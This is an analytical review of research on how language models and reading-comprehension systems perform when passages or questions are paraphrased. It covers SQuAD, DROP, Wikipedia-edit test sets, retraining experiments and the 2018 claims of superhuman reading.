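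Falcon-7B's 28.3% relative drop on the SQuAD 2.0 set is the largest on either set, but it is weak evidence about the model's reading because the starting score was so low. Falcon-7B scored 33% before any rewording, while a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score 51%, since 226 of the 442 questions are unanswerable. Falcon-7B lost 9.3 points, fewer than Gemma-7B lost on the SQuAD 1.1 set. On that set, Falcon-7B had the smallest relative drop of all 22 models.

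One example from the SQuAD 2.0 set is close to a true paraphrase. The passage describes how teams of authors write a report. In the original, coordinating lead authors "are responsible for assembling the contributions of the other authors", and in the edited version they "assemble the contributions". The question asks who is responsible for publishing the material, which neither version mentions. Mistral-7B correctly declined to answer on the original, but on the edited version it named the coordinating lead authors. Unlike the edit that added a second Goldman Sachs executive, this one added nothing that could have misled the model.

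Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Qwen2.5-14B lost less performance than Qwen2.5-3B on both sets, but Falcon-40B lost more than Falcon-7B on the SQuAD 1.1 set. This test used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results don't cover later frontier models.

### Seven harder datasets

The researchers also applied Wikipedia edits to seven other datasets and tested 13 large language models on them:

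| Dataset | Kind of question | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | Combines facts from several paragraphs | 4.7% |
| TyDi QA | Information-seeking | 8.6% |
| Questions written against BiDAF | Span from a SQuAD passage | 11.0% |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | Span from a SQuAD passage | 11.1% |
| Questions written against BERT | Span from a SQuAD passage | 12.7% |
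| DROP | Counting, arithmetic and similar reasoning | 22.2% |

Bartolo and colleagues collected the three sets written to fool models. These sets use SQuAD passages, so they differ from SQuAD 1.1 mainly in their questions. Yet the average loss is 11% to 13%, compared with about 0.6% on SQuAD's own questions. Low starting scores may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. If the models started at only 50 points, an 11% drop would still be 5.5 points, about ten times the loss on SQuAD 1.1. Changing the passage seems to lower scores much more when the question is already hard.

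The drop on BoolQ may be small partly because a model that fails to understand the passage can still guess a yes-or-no answer correctly about half the time.

### The 22% drop on DROP

The DROP figure is the most alarming in the study but probably the least reliable. The researchers conclude that edits significantly impair the models' ability to reason with numbers. That follows only if the original answers are still correct after the edits, which the human check doesn't establish because it covered 210 SQuAD 2.0 examples and none from DROP.

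An edit is more likely to invalidate an answer in DROP than in SQuAD. Suppose a passage describes field goals of 42 and 31 yards, and a question asks how much longer the first was. If an editor corrects 31 to 33, the answer changes from 11 to 9, and a model that reads the new passage correctly will be marked wrong.

In SQuAD, checking that the answer string is still in the passage catches many such changes, because the answer is copied from the passage. In DROP, the answer is often calculated. The answer 11, from subtracting 31 from 42, may not appear in the passage, or may appear for an unrelated reason, so finding it there doesn't show whether 42 and 31 are unchanged. People also routinely edit Wikipedia to update numbers, dates and scores.

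The relative drop is also hard to interpret because the study gives no starting scores for these datasets. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, lost 43% of its score on DROP, while the 3B version lost 8%. If the 1B model started very low, that 43% could be only a few points.

The number of questions may be small too. Several of the reported drops are almost exactly simple fractions: 22.22% is two ninths, 18.18% is two elevenths, 20.0% is a fifth and 33.32% is about a third. This pattern is quite likely if each model answered a few dozen questions correctly, but would be an odd coincidence if each had answered hundreds correctly. With only a few dozen, one or two questions could change a model's drop by several percentage points.

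Some of the decline on DROP may well be real, but measuring how much would require recalculating the answers from the edited passages.

### Rewriting with the question in view

Rewording can also raise scores. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Claude rewrite supporting passages with the question in the prompt, both models usually answered better from the rewritten passages than from the originals. The scores below are exact match for HotpotQA and accuracy for the other two benchmarks:

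| Benchmark | Reader | Original | GPT-3.5's rewrite | Claude's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| HotpotQA | Claude | 47.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| StrategyQA | Claude | 68.9 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| QASC | GPT-3.5 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 91.1 |
| QASC | Claude | 86.3 | 75.7 | 76.9 |

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that a single passage can answer, three of the four comparisons also improved.

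Both studies used HotpotQA, with opposite results. Wikipedia edits to its supporting paragraphs lowered scores by 4.7% on average, while Claude's rewrite raised GPT-3.5's score by 7.1 points, or 20%. Unlike the Wikipedia editors, Claude had seen the questions, and its rewrites did part of the work of answering them. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier findings that related but irrelevant material can mislead a model, so leaving it out helps.

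QASC is a multiple-choice science test whose original passages had little distracting material to remove. They consist of the short facts that the question writers started from, which people had picked out of cleaned collections. The wrong answer options also misled the model that rewrote the passages, so it added distracting material about those options.

A researcher who paraphrases passages with a language model could therefore find a gain or loss that has little to do with how well the model being tested copes with new wording.

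### Tests that reword the question

Most recent work on paraphrase and large language models rewords benchmark questions. None of the four studies here set out to reword a passage the model has to read, so they offer only indirect evidence about reading comprehension.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of questions. The researchers then drew 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings and compared the scores with those on the original questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models did better on the originals, five did about the same and one did worse.

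That count shows how common the drops were but not how large. With thousands of questions, a model's 1,000 scores will lie very close together, so even a small drop puts the original score outside their range. The models' ranking hardly changed.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports larger losses for two small models on ARC, a set of school science questions. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 84% on the easy questions, and Mistral-7B fell from 84% to 74%. On the hard questions, both lost 6 to 7 points. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. An automatic check rejected paraphrases that were too short or identical to the original, but it couldn't detect changes in meaning, some of which Navarro Carranza found by hand.

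Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, excluded every question that came with a passage. The benchmark keeps only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was reliably correct for some wordings and not for others. For each question, Choi measured a model's accuracy on three wordings, with the options in several orders, and took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score, called XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so a higher score means more consistent answers:

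XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, or about 22 points, partly because the questions were chosen based on its inconsistency. Mistral-7B was less accurate than Llama-3.1-8B but more consistent, with an average standard deviation of about 16 points.

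The newest models in these tests are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had GPT-4o paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways, and recorded each model's largest drop among the three. They did the same for word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces. The average drops, in points, include:

| Model | Paraphrase | Word-level changes |
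|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Paraphrasing did almost no harm to any of these models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and warn that it may be able to do better. They also suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier than human wording, because they are more standard and because models may favour text written by models. Passages rewritten by a language model could be easier for the same reasons, so a small drop on them wouldn't guarantee a small drop on passages reworded by people.

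In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompts altered the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases, whereas Lunardi and colleagues found stable rankings. The two results are compatible because a shift of a few points can easily reorder models with similar scores, but it seldom reordered Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models, whose accuracy ranged from near chance to 87%.

### Whether robustness follows from performance

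Some researchers think the problem will mostly disappear as models improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that once a model has mastered a task, it gives consistent answers however the input is worded. They suggest that researchers may need to focus less on measuring robustness separately.

One study tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and stray characters. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Across all pairs of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

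Part of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is always right is always consistent. The researchers therefore compared their results with a chance baseline. If a model is right with probability p in each configuration, independently of the others, it is right in all 24 with probability

p²⁴

The baseline is about 38% for a model that is right 96% of the time and under 1% for one that is right 80% of the time. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and robust on 81% to 94% of the examples, well above their baseline of 33% to 54%.

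But the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that errors fall at random across the configurations. A very confusing review will probably mislead a model in most of them. When errors cluster on a few hard examples like this, as they ordinarily do, the model is consistent on the rest and exceeds the baseline.

The high correlation also comes largely from the range of datasets, since models do better and answer more consistently on film reviews than on graduate science. The correlation doesn't help much in choosing between two models for the same task. On BoolQ, the only reading comprehension dataset in the test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller on 56%.

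The claim still fits the results for Wikipedia edits fairly well. Large language models answer SQuAD's own questions almost perfectly and lose almost nothing on them, but they lose much more on the harder questions about SQuAD passages. GPT-5's result fits less well, because GPT-5 lost more to paraphrase than much weaker models did. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test closed models such as GPT-5, and they made only light changes to the prompt. Their results are a reason to expect small average drops on easy reading tasks, but they don't justify skipping the test, particularly when someone has rewritten the whole passage.

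### Answers from memory

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and its questions and answers have been public since 2016. A large language model may have seen all of them in training, which can make its measured drop in accuracy on paraphrased passages too large or too small.

Memorization can hide a drop in accuracy when a model can answer without using the passage. In the Harvard example, the reworded text no longer states the year of Joseph Willard's death. A model that has memorized the Wikipedia article could still answer 1804, and the answer would look like the result of careful reading. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right on the original passages and 80% on the reworded ones when it has to rely on the text. If it has memorized half of the answers, its scores will be 95% and 90%, and the drop will shrink from ten points to five.

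Memory can also exaggerate a drop. Suppose a model would get 80% right on both the original and paraphrased passages by reading alone. If it also recognises 100 of 1,000 original passages word for word and recalls their answers, it scores 82% on the originals. If the rewording prevents that recognition, its score falls to 80% on the paraphrases, although it reads them just as well.

Wikipedia edits complicate this further, because both versions of a passage were once on the site and a model may have seen either during training. The researchers who used the edits acknowledge that contamination (test material in the training data) may have affected their results for large language models.

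Several of the studies that reword questions suggest memorisation as a possible cause of the drops, but the evidence is weak. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models did worse on the paraphrases of older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but the correlation across six benchmarks was only −0.33 and wasn't statistically significant. Navarro Carranza considers the drops on ARC consistent with memorisation but didn't check whether the models had seen the questions.

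Asking the questions without the passage shows whether a model needs it. Lunardi and colleagues may have done this by accident. Their benchmarks include RACE, the English examination dataset, but their published prompt has a place only for the question and the options. The best models scored 74%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the prompts really contained no passages, the models got most of the answers from general knowledge, clues in the options or memory of the test. Rewording a passage can't lower a model's score much on questions it can answer without the passage, so researchers should measure any drop on the questions it gets wrong when the passage is missing.

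## Why rewording causes errors, and whether training on it helps

Reading comprehension models seem to rely heavily on words that the question shares with the passage. Rewording can remove those words or move them somewhere misleading. Training a model on reworded passages should make it rely less on these shared words, but the gains so far are mostly a few points, measured on questions chosen because models had answered them wrong. Some models also did worse on the original passages after this training.

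### Fifty failures

In 2023, Wu and colleagues read 50 back-translated examples to find out why their models had failed on them. In some, the translation had replaced a key word in the sentence needed for the answer, as when the Super Bowl's "media day" became a "video day". In others, it had changed that sentence's structure. Sometimes it had introduced words from the question elsewhere in the passage, which led the model to the wrong place.

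In one example of changed structure, back-translation rearranged a sentence on steam engines to open with "British engineer Arthur Woolf" instead of his invention. When asked for Woolf's nationality, the model answered "British" on the original passage and "engineer" on the reworded one.

This mistake is odd because the phrase "British engineer Arthur Woolf" is identical in both versions. The model found the right phrase but took the wrong word from it. The paraphrase can't have caused this by removing a match with the question, since "Arthur Woolf" is next to the answer in both versions. Perhaps the phrase's new position at the start of the sentence caused the error. Moving the phrase without changing any other words would test that.

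RoBERTa-large's error on the question about Joseph Willard's death fits word matching better. In the reworded Harvard passage, the date closest to Willard's name is 1803, the year David Tappan died, which the model gave as its answer.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models may mostly be matching words between question and passage. They don't say how many of the 50 failures had each cause, and they warn that causes are hard to separate when the whole passage changes at once. They also read only failures, and these alone can't show which changes cause errors, because back-translation must have changed key words and sentence structure in many passages that the models handled well.

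### Where the rewording falls

Among the answerable questions that Wu and colleagues compared in their 2025 study of Wikipedia edits, the edit had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. The odds of failure were therefore about 4.8 times as high when the edit changed that sentence.

The purpose of the edit mattered much less. Annotators found a similar mix of copy editing, elaboration and other types among the failures, the successes and a third group of 85 edits that had corrected wrong answers. That third group even included some vandalism. Over 40% of the failures involved copy editing, apparently because copy editors changed the answer sentence more often than other editors did.

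About a third of the failures on answerable questions happened even though the answer sentence was intact, so the rest of the passage matters too. One passage describes three sources of the antigens found on tumours, and the question asks for a fourth, which the passage doesn't give. A version of BERT wrongly answered with the third source. After an editor added several kinds of cancer to an earlier sentence, the model correctly declined to answer, although the added cancers have no bearing on whether there is a fourth source.

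### Why models learn to match words

A model may rely on shortcuts because they work on its training questions. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* tests this with two sets of paired items made from SQuAD. Each pair has an easy version that a shortcut can solve and a hard version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

In the first set, the shortcut is to look for the type of answer the question word calls for. The researchers took questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation. They kept a question only if at most a quarter of its main words also appeared in the answer sentence.

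One of these questions asks when Luther graduated. The passage gives two dates, 1501 for entering the University of Erfurt and 1506 for receiving his master's degree, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The easy version leaves out the sentence containing 1501, so a model can answer correctly by picking the only date in the passage.

The second set rewords the passage. The researchers chose questions that shared at least 75% of their main words with the answer sentence, then translated that sentence and kept the result if the overlap fell to 25% or less. In the hard version of the passage, the reworded sentence replaces the original. The easy version contains both, so a model can still find the answer by matching words.

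The researchers trained BiDAF and BERT on ten mixtures of these items, ranging from 0% to 90% easy versions. On the first set, BiDAF's F1 on hard items fell from 69 with no easy items in training to 55 with 90%, while its score on easy items changed little. Both models showed the same trend on both sets. With more than 70% easy items in training, BiDAF learned to match "when" with a date but could no longer pick the right one from Luther's dates.

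The researchers conclude that a high share of shortcut questions makes it harder for models to learn to recognise paraphrases. But the total number of training items stayed the same, so the mixture with 90% shortcut questions had only about 630 hard items, against 6,306 in the all-hard one. Some of the 14-point fall may come from having fewer hard items. Training on those 630 items alone would show how much of the fall this explains.

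BERT also learned the easy items faster. It reached an F1 of 90 on the first set's easy training items after 250 steps, but needed 350 on the hard ones. When the researchers masked part of BERT's last layer to limit how much information it could use for its answer, it needed 96 of the layer's units to reach an F1 of 91 on the easy items and 384 on the hard ones. A model will therefore tend to learn the trick first, and if the trick already answers most of the questions, further training does little to make it learn anything else.

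The questions are reasonably sound. The researchers checked 80 by hand and could answer 76. Of the 36 hard questions they could answer, 30 required recognising a paraphrase.

These results give some reason to think training can fix these errors. Even BiDAF, an old and fairly weak model, learned to handle many paraphrases when its training data required it, and it could still answer the easy items.

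### Early attempts with back-translation

Researchers were adding back-translated passages to training data well before anyone used them to improve robustness. Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) did so in *QANet* to raise scores on ordinary SQuAD questions. Their model trained fast enough to use more data, which they made by translating training passages into French or German and back.

The software produced five translations of each sentence and then five English versions of each translation, giving 25 paraphrases per sentence. A new passage combined one randomly chosen paraphrase of every sentence. The questions stayed as they were, to avoid changing their meaning by accident.

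Unlike the later robustness studies, this method allowed the wording of the answer to change. If the translation turned the "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" into the "Department of Preparatory Studies", a program found the new answer by comparing its pairs of adjacent letters with those in the original answer. This keeps questions that would be dropped if the original answer had to appear unchanged in the paraphrase. It can also teach the model a wrong answer, because preparatory studies aren't the same as pre-professional ones.

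With the extra data, the model reached an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD's test set, compared with 81.8 for the best published result at the time. Yu and colleagues credit the paraphrases with a "non-trivial improvement". The size of that improvement is unclear from the headline scores, because the model's 82.7 without the extra data was measured on the development set rather than the test set.

A year later, back-translation did not improve a stronger model. In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained XLNet-large on six datasets and added back-translated questions and passages in twelve ways. XLNet had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text before this training, whereas QANet started with little more than a fixed list of word vectors.

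XLNet scored 94.50 F1 on SQuAD when trained without the paraphrases and between 93.85 and 94.35 when trained with them. Its average F1 over six datasets it hadn't trained on fell from 68.07 to between 65.55 and 67.54. It lost between 2.1 and 3.7 points on one of the six, the film-plot dataset DuoRC, even though wording varies a great deal there and training on paraphrases might be expected to help.

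Longpre and colleagues also tried choosing which training examples to paraphrase based on how badly their best model did on them. The strongest preference for hard examples led to the lowest average score on the unfamiliar datasets. Many of the hard examples may have poor reference answers, and paraphrasing those would add more bad data.

The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that XLNet's pretraining had already exposed it to many ways of saying the same thing. Translation quality may also have contributed, since Longpre and colleagues used only German, and QANet's French system scored considerably higher than either team's German one on a standard measure of translation. Neither team tested its models on reworded passages, so these results measure only general accuracy. A model could become more robust to rewording without improving on ordinary questions.

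### Retraining on Finnish back-translations

Wu and colleagues tested robustness directly in 2023. They added 8,075 questions on passages translated through Finnish to SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, so the new material made up about 8% of the total. They chose Finnish because it had produced the most valid examples in their human check. Then they retrained five encoder models and tested them again on the 158 questions selected from RoBERTa-large's failures:

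| Model | Original F1, before → after | Reworded F1, before → after | Point gap, before → after | Change in exact matches on reworded passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 73.50 → 73.58 | 39.05 → 36.18 | 34.5 → 37.4 | −4 |
| BERT-large | 81.70 → 85.77 | 40.69 → 43.58 | 41.0 → 42.2 | +2 |
| SpanBERT-large | 84.72 → 88.96 | 42.62 → 48.29 | 42.1 → 40.7 | +9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 92.64 → 93.52 | 54.16 → 55.78 | 38.5 → 37.7 | +4 |
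| DeBERTa-large | 93.58 → 94.81 | 49.74 → 51.77 | 43.8 → 43.0 | +3 |

Four of the five models improved on the reworded passages. DeBERTa gained 2.0 points, and SpanBERT gained the most, at 5.7 points. DistilBERT lost 2.9 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the invalid examples in the new training data may have hurt it, or that paraphrased passages are too hard for such a small model.

Retraining barely changed the gap between scores on original and reworded passages, which averaged 40.0 points across the five models before and 40.2 after. BERT improved on both, but more on the originals, so its gap widened from 41.0 to 42.2 points even though its relative drop shrank from 50.2% to 49.2%. If robustness means losing less when the wording changes, the training had almost no effect on it, but most of the models did get somewhat better at answering these questions in either wording.

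Even that improvement is uncertain, because the changes amount to two to nine questions out of 158 and models vary from one training run to the next. SpanBERT's net gain of nine would be convincing if it had corrected nine answers and lost none, but it could easily be chance if the model had corrected 20 and lost 11. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth. The gains on original passages are doubtful for the same reasons, especially as Longpre and colleagues found no such gain when they tested on far more SQuAD questions.

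The test may also overstate how well the method works. The same collection of translation models produced the training and test passages, and some of the test passages were translated by way of Finnish. Training could have improved a model's accuracy on the peculiar English of translation software without improving it on paraphrases written by people.

The effect may have been so small because too few of the training questions were hard. In the shortcut experiments, BiDAF did best when all its training questions were hard. Wu and colleagues kept a question if its answer survived translation, regardless of how many words it still shared with the passage, so many of their 8,075 questions could probably still be answered by matching words. The ordinary SQuAD questions also outnumbered them by more than ten to one.

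### Retraining on Wikipedia edits

In 2025, Wu and colleagues used more data, and people had written it. They collected the revision histories of the articles in SQuAD's training set and found 5,262 edited passages with 22,033 questions, which came to about a fifth of the combined training data for SQuAD 1.1. They retrained six encoder models and tested them on the 234 challenge questions from the development set:

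| Model | Original F1, before → after | Edited F1, before → after | Relative drop, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.45 → 63.44 | 47.60 → 51.87 | 32.4% → 18.2% |
| BERT-large (cased) | 83.66 → 80.14 | 70.23 → 67.50 | 16.1% → 15.8% |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.20 → 86.60 | 74.77 → 76.05 | 15.2% → 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.21 → 87.15 | 79.47 → 76.53 | 11.9% → 12.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (version 2) | 89.64 → 90.93 | 78.77 → 81.07 | 12.1% → 10.8% |
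| DeBERTa-large | 92.50 → 91.84 | 78.48 → 81.53 | 15.2% → 11.2% |

DeBERTa had one of the better results, with eight more exact matches on the edited passages and one fewer on the originals. ALBERT improved on both.

DistilBERT's relative drop shrank by far the most, but this is weak evidence that the training helps. The gap between its two scores narrowed by 11.3 points, and 7.0 of those came from a lower score on the original passages. BERT-large's relative drop also shrank slightly, even though it scored lower on both versions. A smaller drop is an improvement only if the score on the reworded passages has risen.

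On the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set, all six models improved by 1.5 to 4.5 points on the edited passages, but five got worse on the originals.

Some of this pattern would probably appear even if the new training data were useless. The challenge sets' questions were chosen because encoder models got them right on one version of the passage and wrong on the other, and the six retrained models were among those that made the errors. Some of those errors were chance results of a single training run, so the same model trained again will tend to get right some of the edited questions it missed and miss some of the originals it got right by chance. The 2023 retraining doesn't have this problem, because its questions came from RoBERTa-large's failures and RoBERTa-large wasn't one of the five retrained models.

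Wu and colleagues compared each retrained model with the same model before retraining. A better comparison would be with a fresh copy trained on ordinary SQuAD data from a different random start, because any advantage over that copy would have to come from the edits.

### Training on other kinds of noise

Wu and colleagues also tried thirteen artificial ways of altering the training passages. Some shuffled letters or imitated the errors of scanning software, and others deleted, inserted or swapped words. The one closest to paraphrasing replaced words with synonyms. Training on these altered passages also helped the models handle the Wikipedia edits, in some cases more than training on real edits did. The weakest model, DistilBERT, benefited most.

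Scrambled letters don't teach a model about paraphrase, so the gains from real edits may not come from learning to recognise equivalent wordings either. Many kinds of noise might make a model less dependent on particular words. The same pattern would also appear if the model began answering the selected questions correctly by chance, because that would happen whatever the new data contained.

The ParaBank experiments did not use selected questions. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, the researchers trained BERT and BiDAF on clean passages, altered passages, a half-and-half mixture, or the full clean and altered sets together, then tested every model on fully altered passages. When the alteration replaced characters with lookalikes, training on altered text clearly helped, and the proportion of altered text made little difference.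 When the alteration was paraphrase, they found no statistically significant effect from training on it.

This null result says little about whether training can repair real damage, because these mild paraphrases left hardly anything to repair.

The researchers also combined three models, one trained on clean text, one on half-altered text and one on fully altered text. The combined answer kept only the words that at least two of the models had included in their answers. This helped on TriviaQA but not on SQuAD, where the models made fewer errors to begin with.

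### Remedies for large language models

Putting worked examples in the prompt would take much less computation than retraining, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether it helps a language model read reworded passages. In 2023, worked examples made GPT-3.5-turbo less precise at a different task, judging whether test items were valid. In 2025, Wu and colleagues left the robustness of large language models to future work.

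Choi tried fine-tuning instead, on multiple-choice questions without passages. Each training example contained a question and a paraphrase of it. The instructions told the model to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase with the same meaning, and check that it would choose the same option for both. Choi trained three small models this way, using a method called LoRA that adjusts a small number of added weights. The spread in this table is the average standard deviation across wordings, converted from Choi's XParaCon score, so lower is better:

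| Model and questions | Accuracy, before → after | Spread in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22 → 16 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 16 → 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 14 → 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

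On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost over five points of accuracy, so some of the added consistency must come from giving the same wrong answer each time. Mistral became more accurate on mathematics but slightly less consistent.

Llama's consistency improved the most, but Choi had selected the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent on them. The smaller improvements in Mistral and Qwen on general knowledge are better evidence that the training works.

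*Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers usually select paraphrases for similar meaning and variety. It proposes generating paraphrases that expose unstable answers and training on them. This work also concerns reworded questions. Applying the method to passages would require a strict check on meaning, because searching for paraphrases that make a model fail will also turn up passages that no longer contain the answer.

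### Gains and costs

The average changes in F1 from the two studies that retrained models for reworded passages are small:

| Data added to training | Test questions | Average change on reworded passages | Average change on original passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish back-translations | 158, five models | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Wikipedia edits, SQuAD 1.1 | 234, six models | +0.9 | −2.4 |
| Wikipedia edits, SQuAD 2.0 | 442, six models | +2.8 | −1.4 |

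Training on back-translated passages didn't visibly hurt most models, but it didn't narrow the gap between their scores on original and paraphrased passages. Training on Wikipedia edits did narrow it, partly by lowering scores on the originals. The best evidence for training on edits is DeBERTa, which gained three points on edited passages and lost less than one on the originals, though selection probably accounts for some of that.

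All three rows come from questions chosen because models failed them, and neither study reports how the retrained models did on a full set of reworded passages. The possible benefit on a full set is much smaller, because RoBERTa-large lost only about two F1 points on passages translated into the better pivot languages and back. Broken text caused some of that loss, and training can't restore an answer that the translation destroyed, so it might recover about a point. If training also lowered scores on ordinary passages by a point, as training on the Wikipedia edits might, a user whose passages were mostly in ordinary wording would be worse off.

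The BiDAF experiment, in which the hard training items couldn't be solved by matching words, is more promising. Nobody in these studies has trained a strong model on a large set of passages reworded that thoroughly and had people check that the answers were still correct.

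## What a drop says about claims of superhuman reading

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their models had matched or beaten people at reading. Five years later, Wu and colleagues concluded from their paraphrase results that reading comprehension systems are "still far away from real language understanding". Both claims depend on flawed comparisons between models and people.

### The announcements of 2018

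Alibaba made a bolder claim than Microsoft. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, called the result a "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft claimed only that its AI can read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person", in a headline listed on its *News & features* page. Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia added that people were still much better at understanding complexity and nuance.

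The press preferred the bolder claim that computers now read better than people. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, described the test as more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of all of SQuAD, which is mostly training material, and the test itself has 9,533 questions. Alibaba's model scored 82.44 on exact match, compared with 82.304 for humans, a lead of about 13 questions. Microsoft's lead was about 33. Humans still had the higher F1 score until September.

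Researchers objected at once. In the Verge article *No, machines can't read better than humans* (2018), James Vincent quoted Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, as saying that a model can just look for dates in the passage when the question is when someone was born. Liang also said that elementary school reading tests are harder, because they include questions about why people did things and what would have happened otherwise.

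Stephen Merity, a researcher at Salesforce, said it was "madness" to call the result superhuman, according to Valley News. He pointed out that the model would always give an answer, even when the paragraph didn't contain one. SQuAD 2.0 soon tested for this, but models passed the human F1 on the new test within ten months, according to the AI Index.

### How the human score was made

Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance using crowdworkers' answers, without seeking out good readers. They treated the second answer to each question as the human one and scored it against the others. They recommended spending two minutes on every five questions and paid $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and 6 cents per question.

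This way of marking favours models. A model's answer can match any of the reference answers, but the person's answer is taken from that set, so it has one fewer to match. The three reference answers about the size of the Harvard library all differ, so the person scores zero on exact match whichever one the researchers pick, while a model that gives any of them gets full marks.

Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a similar case. One worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others gave "Scottish Parliament building". This difference lowered the human score, but a model that answered "Edinburgh" would not have lost any points.

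People scored lower on some kinds of answer than others. On the development set of version 1.0, human F1 was 95.4 for answers that name a person and 93.9 for dates, but only 82.4 for verb phrases, where it is much less clear which words to include. Human scores also varied between the two parts of version 1.0. People's exact match was 80.3 on the development set and 77.0 on the test set, a difference about 24 times Alibaba's narrow lead.

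Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told Vincent that the human test was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. He blamed the media and public relations for the misunderstanding. This slightly understates the role of SQuAD's creators, who wrote that they had collected the extra answers partly to get "an indication of human performance" and used the human score to show how much models still had to improve.

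Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), argue that human baselines like this one are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance. By then the best systems scored 8.3 points higher than people on exact match on SQuAD 1.1. The people in that comparison were arbitrary workers, whereas IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Tedeschi and colleagues think that scoring one worker's answers against those of two others probably underestimates people, and that mediocre pay may have lowered the scores further.

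They found larger problems in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. On BoolQ, its set of yes-or-no reading questions, people answered only 100, about 3% of the test, while systems answered the whole test. Some reference answers are also wrong. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the reference answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". A careful person will answer "false" and be marked wrong, while a system might learn patterns that lead it to the expected answer.

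Tedeschi and colleagues don't measure how much these faults matter on SQuAD, but Miller, Krauth and colleagues had already done so in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) by taking the test themselves. Each of them practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the references, before they answered about 1,000 development questions. They averaged 95.1 F1, compared with 91.2 for the crowdworkers. XLNet, the strongest model they tested, also scored 95.1.

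Practice, feedback and motivation therefore added about four points, which equaled XLNet's lead over the crowdworkers. Over 500 questions, the researchers had learned what a SQuAD answer looks like, as models do in training, but they presumably hadn't become better readers.

### The argument from paraphrase

Paraphrase offers a different argument against superhuman reading, which doesn't depend on how well crowdworkers did in 2016:

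1. When a passage is in new words with the same meaning, people can still answer the questions.
2. Models that beat the human score on the original passages fail on the reworded ones.
3. The models' success must therefore have depended on particular words, especially those shared by question and passage.
4. So the models don't understand what they read.

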